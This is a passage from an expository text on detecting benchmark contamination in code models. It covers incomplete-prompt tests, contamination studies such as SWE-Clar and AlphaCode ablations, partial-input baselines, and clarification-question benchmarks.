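A pass shows that the program contains D only if the hidden tests reject the stranger's program, which lacks D. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their tests more fully in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from paid software jobs on the freelance site Upwork and prepared three programs for each: a reference solution, a different program that meets the same requirements, and one that breaks a single requirement. The tests had to accept the first two and reject the third. In an incomplete-prompt test, the stranger's program is already the faulty one. It is worth adding a second correct program, because tests that reject it depend on another detail that the tester hasn't noticed.

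### Other ways to supply the missing detail

Models often solve problems even when the descriptions are poor. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous wording lowered first-attempt pass rates by an average of 7.22 percentage points, or about 16% of the original rate. Models therefore still succeeded most of the time on problems they could solve with the original wording, and such a success has at least five explanations besides memory of the particular problem.

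**Inference from the rest of the prompt.** In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested three models on 182 LiveCodeBench problems from after 1 January 2025, the date they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. When the descriptions omitted information or made it vague, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell only from 30.8% to 28.5%, and the other two models lost less than three points each. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, because the problems are so recent. The examples in the prompts probably supplied much of the missing information, which supports the view that redundancy protects models on LiveCodeBench. On MBPP, where the short descriptions come with few other clues, making them incomplete cut Claude's pass rate from 79.7% to 39.1%.

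To test for inference, the tester can change the suspected clue. If the prompt for The Last Big Night still has an example, the tester can rewrite the example so that the earliest night comes first. A model that relies on it should switch to the new order.

In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o correctly handled 33% of requests that lacked necessary information. A model can sometimes fill such a gap with a conventional default, which requires no memory of the test. For example, if asked to report on "the stock performance today", it may assume that the user means the S&P 500, the most widely followed American share index, and that assumption is often right.

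A model may fill a gap this way without noticing it. When Larbi and colleagues asked models to tell clear programming descriptions from unclear ones, the correlation between the models' answers and the correct ones ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. So a model that writes a program without mentioning a gap has not shown that it knew the missing detail.

Running the prompt many times won't expose a default either. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini write ten programs for each incomplete MBPP task. For 56.1% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically on the tests. For 32.3%, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with about 11% for the original descriptions. This can happen even with an original MBPP description: one original task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text, and Claude consistently returned the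 largest number, although the tests require the largest whole number. Getting the same detail ten times is therefore evidence against luck but not against a strong default.

A better check is to leave the same gap in a new problem. If the model supplies the same detail there, that detail is probably a default. Comparing an older model with a newer one is less reliable because defaults change between versions. Yang and colleagues, who studied unstated requirements in prompts for tasks such as travel advice, found that a 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" without being asked to. A newer model may likewise start to supply a detail without having been trained on the problem.

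A success may show only that the model knows a standard algorithm. The first few words of a problem may be enough to suggest the algorithm, and the model can then write a correct program from general knowledge. The tester should check whether the program also contains choices that the algorithm leaves open. For example, knowing the method is enough to answer the opening of Two Sum with the usual one-pass search, but it doesn't explain why the program would also count positions from 1, as the MATLAB version does, in a language that counts from 0.

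A model can learn the name of a library option, such as Django's `edit_only`, from release notes. To check for this, the tester can ask which options the function accepts, without mentioning the task. If the model lists the option, it could have used it without remembering the task, so its success is weaker evidence of memorisation. The check can't rule out memorisation, though, because the model may have learned the name from the gold patch.

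The usual remedy for lucky guesses is to remove several unrelated details, because a model is unlikely to guess them all. In one condition, *SWE-Clar* gave models only the client's incomplete request and some starting files, and did not let them ask questions. GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements but completed only 6% of the tasks, which have about five requirements each. GLM-5.3 Flash met 36.0% and completed 5%. With complete requirements, the two models completed 75% and 71% of the tasks, so missing information accounted for most of the failures.

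These figures also show that matching five details is much stronger evidence than matching one, but not as strong as multiplying the odds suggests. If Luna had a 37.5% chance of meeting each requirement independently, it would meet all five about 0.7% of the time (0.375^5). It completed 6% of the tasks, roughly eight times as many. Some tasks probably had requirements that were all fairly easy to infer, and the request or files revealed some requirements outright.

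### Which problem did the model train on?

A tester who has ruled out all five explanations can be fairly sure that the detail came from training, but not that the model trained on this exact problem. The model could have seen an adaptation or translation of the problem, or many programs that share its logic.

Meeus and colleagues found evidence of the last possibility when they compared versions of a model from before and after it trained on a collection of code. For each Python function, they counted near-duplicates in the training data, separating those with similar text from those with similar meaning but different text. Functions whose behaviour the later version reproduced with different text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning but only 0.9 in text. Functions that it reproduced in neither meaning nor text averaged 14 and 0.2. The model may have learned the shared logic from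 dozens of variants without storing any one of them. Deleting exact copies of a benchmark's problems from the training data may therefore not be enough to prevent contamination.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists possible results for The Last Big Night, from the weakest evidence of memorisation to the strongest.

| Result | Example | Most likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The program passes the tests | It passes without the size limits | It did not need the missing detail |
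| It supplies a conventional detail | It prints -1 when there is no big night, in a version of the problem that requires this | A common default |
| It supplies an arbitrary detail | It prints NONE in capitals | Chance, or a habit from similar problems |
| It supplies several unrelated arbitrary details | It prints NONE, reads the latest night first and never counts night 1 as big | A close variant of the problem in the training data |
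| It reproduces wording that no requirement dictates | A comment mentions a lighthouse keeper, although the tester has removed the story | Almost none, if the wording is distinctive |

Wording is such good evidence of memorisation because it doesn't affect whether the program is correct. A model can work out the order of the counts by solving part of the problem, but it can't deduce a lighthouse keeper that way. The wording must be distinctive, though. Reproducing HackerRank's standard comment about where to enter code shows only that a model knows the site, while reproducing HumanEval's misspelling "examble" points to one particular text.

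This ranks evidence that the model has seen the problem, and the strongest evidence can come with a program that doesn't work. For example, a model could write a comment about a lighthouse keeper above code that gives the wrong answer. Meeus and colleagues found that 66.9% of the functions they flagged for textual similarity did not behave like the originals. Some shared only standard code or descriptive text with the originals.

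### Why the score may not reflect recall

The full prompt includes D, the detail missing from the incomplete prompt. A contestant who remembers that The Last Big Night prints NONE gains nothing if the instructions already say so. Recalling D helps a model with the incomplete prompt, but memory can raise its score on the full prompt only if it also recalls something about the solution to a problem it would otherwise have failed.

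How far exposure raises scores is therefore a separate question, which researchers have studied in several ways. Meeus and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they had versions of the same model with and without the extra training. To compare behaviour, they had an AI agent set up a working environment for each function and run the original and the model's version on ten inputs. They counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched, including any error messages and changes to files.

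Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo-3-32B, the largest model, reproduced, so a search for copied programs can greatly underestimate what a model has learned from its training data. But the version without the extra training also did well on some datasets. It matched the behaviour of 6.3% of the C functions, while the extra training accounted for new matches with differently written code on 3.4%.

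Even the 3.4% may include some general improvement. The later version had trained on much more than the functions in the test, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made it better at programming. Because the prompts did not describe the functions, the figures measure how often exposure lets a model fill in missing behaviour, not how many more tasks it can solve with full instructions.

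### Seeing the task, the solution or both

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Contamination Means Overestimation?* whether it matters which part of a benchmark problem a model has seen. They distinguished four kinds of exposure: the task alone, the solution alone, both in separate places, and both together. They tested two older models with public training data, LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion).

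For each comparison, they chose 100 samples that matched one kind of exposure. They made a control version of each sample by changing parts of the function and variable names in both the task and the solution, so that the models would not have seen it. Only exposure to the task and solution together made a consistent difference. The table gives the results for writing code from a description. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the program's text resembles the reference solution, with less weight on sequences that are common in all code.

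| Model and language | Seen in training | Control | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Java | 21.33 | 19.49 | 9% |
| LLaMA, Python | 6.98 | 5.98 | 17% |
| StarCoder, Java | 27.90 | 25.35 | 10% |
| StarCoder, Python | 5.75 | 4.72 | 22% |

The paper reports gains of 5.62 to 21.82% for code generation across two similarity measures. The 21.82% gain is only about one point on the measure's scale. More importantly, nobody ran the programs. A model that has seen a solution may imitate its style and score higher on similarity without solving any more problems, so these percentages can't be subtracted from a benchmark's pass rate.

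The results for exposure to the solution alone make it less likely that the new names made the control samples harder. Those controls had new names too, and the models did no worse on them. On Java, StarCoder even scored higher on the controls (50.81) than on the samples with solutions it had seen (47.83).

The lack of an effect from the other kinds of exposure is weaker evidence, because a small benefit would be easy to miss with 100 samples per comparison. The researchers also couldn't test LLaMA and StarCoder on programming descriptions that had appeared in training without their solutions, since such descriptions are scarce. The case where a model remembers a problem but has never seen a solution matters most here.

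The effect of exposure to test problems can depend heavily on later training. Researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch twice, once with the test problems and solutions in its data and once without. On translating Java into C#, the exposed model scored 41.48 for similarity to the reference, and the other scored 10.00. After further training on thousands of other translation examples, they scored 34.04 and 33.97, so the benefit of exposure had disappeared. A model of 150 million parameters is a poor guide to current ones, but the result refutes the assumption that exposure always inflates a score.

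### Sensitivity to small changes

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the benefit of memorisation without access to an unexposed model. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks and altered each input at up to five increasing strengths. They paraphrased programming descriptions in wording increasingly far from the original. For tasks that start from code, such as repairing a bug, they gave random names to more and more variables.

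They collected three answers at each strength and measured the largest drop in performance from one strength to the next. The idea is that a model should do well on a memorised problem until the wording differs too much from what it memorised, then fail suddenly. If it understands the problem, its performance should decline more gradually, if at all.

StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the code-generation benchmarks. This fits StarCoder's training data, which the paper says included APPS. But the paper says the data also included CodeContests, another of the 19 benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity there was far lower. The method therefore gave a clear signal for only one of the two known exposures.

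Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of 854 bugs from Java projects, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of repairs to security flaws. On other repair benchmarks it was 0.5 to 0.8. Many researchers suspect that models have memorised Defects4J and CVEFixes, but Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from them instead.

A low sensitivity score does not rule out memorisation, and the paper itself gives a reason. A model that has seen many copies of a problem may still recognise it after small changes, so heavy memorisation could produce a low score. A model that fails every version of a problem, including the original, also has a sensitivity of zero. Nor does a high score prove memorisation, since a model with a weak grasp of a task may fail when the wording changes even if it has never seen the problem. Because the method takes the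 largest of several drops, ordinary variation between answers will also tend to push the score up.

Testing sensitivity to small prompt changes is more useful alongside an incomplete-prompt test. If a model supplies arbitrary missing details and also fails when the full prompt changes slightly, its success with the original prompt probably depends on recall. If it supplies the details but still performs well after the changes, it may be able to solve the problem without recall, or it may have memorised the problem so well that small changes make no difference. Changing the task itself, as in the four-cell comparison, can help to distinguish these two explanations.

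### Correcting a benchmark score

To correct a score, one needs to know how the model would have done without exposure. Let F be its score with full prompts, r the share of all problems that it passes with the help of a recalled solution, and a the share of those that it could have solved unaided. Memory then added r(1 − a) to the score, and the corrected score is

F − r(1 − a).

Suppose that a model passes 80 of 100 problems, with help from a recalled solution on 40 of them. These are the corrected scores for three values of a:

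| Could have solved unaided (a) | Passes due to memory | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 76 |
| 50% | 20 | 60 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 |

An incomplete-prompt test gives no information about a. It does not measure this r directly either, because it shows how often the model recalls a missing detail, not a solution. The tester can narrow that gap by comparing the text and behaviour of programs the model writes from full prompts with those of published solutions. Resemblance is stronger evidence of recall when the programs share choices that the task leaves open, since two correct programs will behave alike anyway.

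The best way to estimate *a* would be to give full prompts to two versions of the same model, one from before it saw the problems and one from after, and run the hidden tests on their programs. Developers seldom publish such versions, and the later one may have improved for other reasons. More practical substitutes are new problems of equal difficulty and changed versions of the recalled problems, although with the changed versions, knowing the old solution could help or mislead the model.

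Without an estimate of a, even a reliable r gives only a range for the corrected score, which is 40 to 80 in the example. For ERNIE on HumanEval, the range is from 3.66, with every leaked problem counted as wrong, to its original score of 100.

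## What a failure shows

Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, saw failures on incomplete prompts as a good sign. Their 2022 paper, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, described a system that wrote programs for Codeforces contests. AlphaCode solved fewer problems when they removed or changed parts of the problem descriptions. They concluded that it relied on the description and did not simply try every program that might suit the topic.

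### AlphaCode with parts of the description missing

AlphaCode wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted up to ten of the rest. A problem counted as solved if any submission passed the hidden tests. The researchers ran these experiments on small versions of the system because the full one, with 41 billion parameters, was expensive to run.

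| Share of problems solved | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 8.3% | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Examples removed | 5.9% | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| Task description removed | 5.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Input/output specification removed | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Removing the specification lowered the solve rate most, probably because the model then had to guess how to read the input. The result without the task description is more surprising, since the two larger models still solved about half as many problems as before. Codeforces problems often repeat the objective in the output section, which may explain much of this. With 1,024 attempts and examples to check them against, the system could also make many wrong guesses and still find a correct solution.

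In another experiment, the researchers used one easy problem, finding the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. The 1-billion-parameter model wrote 50,000 programs for each version.

| Version of the problem | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% |
| Same task, told as a longer story | 19.4% |
| Any two numbers, not just neighbours | 3.2% |
| Smallest product instead of largest | 0.1% |
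| An unnamed function instead of the product | 0.03% |

The paper calls the changed versions "incorrect" rewordings, so the researchers probably kept the original tests. If so, the 0.1% is a good result, because AlphaCode almost never wrote the old program when the prompt asked for the opposite. Codex did write the old program when Karmakar, D'Ambros and colleagues changed a HackerRank problem from a sum to a product. But the 0.1% doesn't show how often AlphaCode solved the new task.

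The unnamed function is a less clean test. The prompt kept an example in which 69 and 69 give 4,761, their product, so a careful person could have worked out the function. It also referred to all pairs instead of neighbours, so it was misleading as well as incomplete.

AlphaCode's training data all predated the test problems, so it contained no published solutions to them. Li and colleagues also searched the training data for passages that matched AlphaCode's correct programs. The matches were about as long as those for human contestants' programs, and most were routine code for reading input. Their conclusion therefore holds for new problems. AlphaCode could still have reproduced solutions to older problems from its training data, and the researchers don't report making the same cuts to those problems. The table above would supply the guess rates for such a test.

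Djiré and colleagues, by contrast, interpret sharp drops on reworded prompts as a possible sign of memorisation. The two interpretations are compatible because they concern different changes to the prompt. Replacing seven words with synonyms lowered AlphaCode's solve rate only from 13.5% to 12.5%, while deleting each word with a probability of 40% lowered it to 6.7%. If a model works from the prompt, its solve rate should fall only a little when the wording changes and much more when information is removed.

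### How a model can fail on a problem it has memorised

Suppose The Last Big Night, the invented problem about ships, has been public for years and a model has memorised it. The model could still fail an incomplete version.

The tester may have removed the words that trigger the memory. For example, a tester who deletes the order of the counts might also replace the lighthouse keeper with "someone" and rename the function to `solve`. The phrase "lighthouse keeper" might have been enough for the model to recall the published program, but the edited prompt describes an ordinary exercise about a list of numbers.

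Factual questions show how much recall can depend on the prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and separated facts that a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not produce. The strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason first. Success also depended on the direction of the question, for example whether a model had to name a book's author or an author's book. Failure to extract a text is similarly inconclusive, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, because a model may have memorised text that cannot be extracted.

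A model may also have memorised the published program but not use it. If the prompt doesn't give the order of the counts, the natural reading is that they start with the earliest night, and a model that follows instructions closely may write its program for that order. The program will then fail the hidden tests, even if it includes a comment that the original problem lists the latest night first.

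Training can have a similar effect. A model trained to check unclear requirements may ask which night comes first even if it remembers the answer. Another may decline to write anything until the prompt is complete.

Finally, exposure may help a model with the full prompt but not with the incomplete one. Suppose the model trained on a version about a baker, which lists the earliest day first and prints -1 when there is no big day. It would have learned to keep a running total, which helps with the full lighthouse problem, but it could not supply NONE or the reversed order when the prompt omits them. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that paraphrased benchmark problems can raise scores even when searches for matching text miss them.

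Later training can also hide the traces of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, after training on data that included three copies of each. A version trained on a similar amount of clean data averaged 42.5%. Anand reports that a brief stage of reinforcement learning afterwards hid the contamination from detection methods.

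Anand found a possible missed detection in partial-prompt tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Wu and colleagues tested, completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek trained that model further to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6%. The newer model may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems but lost the ability to recite them. It may instead have lost both, so Anand does not treat the result as proof of a missed detection.

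These possibilities limit how much a failure should change the tester's mind. Let m be the probability, before the test, that the model has memorised a problem, h the pass rate on memorised problems, and g the guess rate. After a failure, the probability that the model has memorised the problem is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)(1 − g)].

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has memorised a problem (m = 0.5) and a 10% chance that it passes the test if it hasn't (g = 0.1). A failure lowers the probability of memorisation from 50% to 10% if the model passes on 90% of memorised problems (h = 0.9), but only to 47% if it passes on 20% of them (h = 0.2). A failure is therefore good evidence against memorisation only if the model usually passes on problems it has memorised.

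Measuring h requires a model with known training data. Anand came close with Olmo 3 by searching its predecessor's data for MATH-500 problems. Olmo 3 closely completed 1 of the 28 problems found in a large collection of web pages, and 16 of the 163 found in none of the data searched. On these figures, the test did not detect exposure. But Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark problems from the later stages of its training, so it may not have memorised the 28.

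### Shortcuts that need both halves of the input

Researchers in natural language inference had the same problem before code models became common. In this task, a program decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To check a dataset for shortcuts, researchers train a new model on the hypotheses alone. If it does well, the dataset contains clues that make the premise unnecessary. Some researchers also took a poor result as a sign that the dataset was sound.

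In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets that show why this is a mistake. They first made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label itself. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because each hypothesis appears once with each label, but a model with the full input can get every example right by copying the label from the premise.

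Testing the premise alone would expose that trick, so they split the answer between the two sentences. Each premise received one code word (A, C or E) and each hypothesis another (B, D or F). Together they gave the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| **Premise has C** | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
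| **Premise has E** | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Every row and column contains all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't rule out any label. Both partial tests therefore fail, even though the full input gives away the answer.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI, a real dataset. Their model was right 70.1% of the time with only the hypothesis and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. With that word, the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the whole premise. For instance, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly answered that the premise and hypothesis contradict each other. Several similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

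Recall of a program can also depend on a combination of clues. Suppose several published problems feature a lighthouse keeper, and several others ask for the last number larger than all the earlier ones combined. The story and the rule then identify The Last Big Night only when they appear together. A model might fail when the tester removes either one, yet recite the published program when given the full prompt.

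A failure may mean even less for a code model than for the models in Feng and colleagues' study. Researchers train a hypothesis-only model on partial inputs, so it can learn any clue those inputs contain. A code model has mostly seen complete problems, and the tester gives it a fragment without first training it on fragments.

### Failing without solving

A failure on an incomplete prompt also doesn't show that a model solves problems by reasoning, because the model may be unable to solve them at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode failed 86% of the problems even with complete prompts, so most of its failures on incomplete ones are not evidence that the missing text mattered.

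A model that can solve the full problem may still fail the incomplete version for reasons other than the missing text. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards, and they deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. In another problem, they deleted an example showing that `ABC` should become `ABCBA`, the shortest palindrome that begins with `ABC`. The model produced `ABCCBA`.

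Fang and colleagues attribute both failures to the missing details. But the prompts printed in the paper still included the 100 cards and the request for a shortest palindrome. Both programs broke instructions that the model had been given, so they are poor evidence that it reasoned carefully from the prompt.

### When a question is the best answer

If a missing detail can't be inferred, a competent programmer would ask for it. Several benchmarks now measure whether models do the same. Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, rewrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand and told models either to write code or to ask clarifying questions. GPT-3.5, which could see the original problem, answered the questions, and the model then wrote its program. These are the results for four of the models on the incomplete versions:

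| Model | Asked questions | Passed: original | Passed: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 48.7% | 71.8% | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 31.7% | 65.6% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama | 7.7% | 29.9% | 15.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 1.3% | 76.8% | 47.0% |

CodeQwen passed 47% of the incomplete problems while asking almost no questions. HumanEval is widely copied, so CodeQwen may have recalled the solutions, but its passes are unreliable evidence of this because the model that answered questions sometimes supplied missing information without being asked. In a sample of replies, reviewers found that it did so for 40.7% of CodeQwen's replies that contained no question, but for only 0.9% of ChatGPT's.

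Wu and Fard also deleted random blocks of text. ChatGPT asked questions about 5.5% of the problems when half the description was missing and 54.1% when nine-tenths was missing. Its programs passed a slightly larger average share of the tests in the second case, 44.8% compared with 41.1%, probably because it received more answers. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that some of the hand-made changes were too small to need a question, and revises them. In those cases, a model may have been right to write code without asking.

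Fang and colleagues used stricter rules. A model could ask one question at a time and received the missing detail only if its question matched one they had prepared. Asking about every missing detail would have taken about 1.65 questions per problem on average.

| Model | Questions per problem | Passed: full prompt | Passed: incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
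| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |

DeepSeek asked five times as many questions as Claude, yet each scored 78% as high as it had with full prompts. Claude must have supplied many details itself or not needed them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of the original problems, but they have no control to separate memory from inference. *CONTRA* (2026) used the same benchmark to test agents built on newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that methods that let the model decide when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions.

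Whether a model asks questions also depends on its training. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, and it became better at asking questions and at completing tasks. Two models that have memorised a problem equally well could therefore get very different results on an incomplete-prompt test.

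### Retests after a failure

The tester should first run the full prompt several times. If the model usually fails then too, its failure on the incomplete prompt is uninformative. A single run isn't enough, since even typing errors in the prompt changed many results on LiveCodeBench.

The next step is to restore one part at a time. Suppose the model failed The Last Big Night without the title, the lighthouse keeper, the examples or the order of the counts. These retests separate the likely causes:

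| Retest | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restore only the order | Passes | The model can write the program but lacked this fact |
| Restore only the title and the lighthouse keeper | Passes | The original wording triggered a memory |
| Allow questions and answer them | Asks about the order, then passes | The model noticed the gap and can write the program |
| Ask for the order used in the published problem | Says that the latest night comes first | The model may remember the problem but have chosen another reading |

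Restoring the title and the lighthouse keeper is especially useful because neither reveals the order, so a model that passes only after they are restored has probably recognised the problem. The tester can also add other cues, such as the name of the contest site or the original function name. If the model can reason before answering, the tester should allow it, because reasoning helped models recover many of the facts they could not recall directly.

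Restoring informative text also makes guessing easier. Anand found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 3.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly from the first 40% of the text, 8.8% from 60% and 25.4% from 80%. Some of that rise probably reflects easier guessing rather than memory, because the model also completed 13.3% of recent AIME problems from 80% of the text, and none from the shorter cuts. When Anand discounted endings that other families of models could also produce, the share of close matches on MATH-500 rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%. Testers should therefore restore the same kinds of text in fresh problems for comparison.

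When the tester allows questions, the answers should contain only what the model asked for. In one of Wu and Fard's examples, the missing detail was that overlapping matches count. DeepSeek Coder asked what to do if the search text was absent or empty, and whether there were any specific requirements. The reply told it about overlaps even though it hadn't asked about them. A fixed list of answers, like Fang and colleagues', avoids most of this problem. If the model asks about the order, the tester can also have it guess before answering its question. A model that correctly guesses both the reversed order and NONE may have memorised the problem, even though it asked a sensible question.

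An agent may ask nothing at the start because it needs to begin work before it notices what is missing. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured information in 300 software and database tasks, then compared results when agents had the full information and when they could ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69.1% with full information but only 9.4% when it had to ask for the rest. On the database tasks, its questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the task description.
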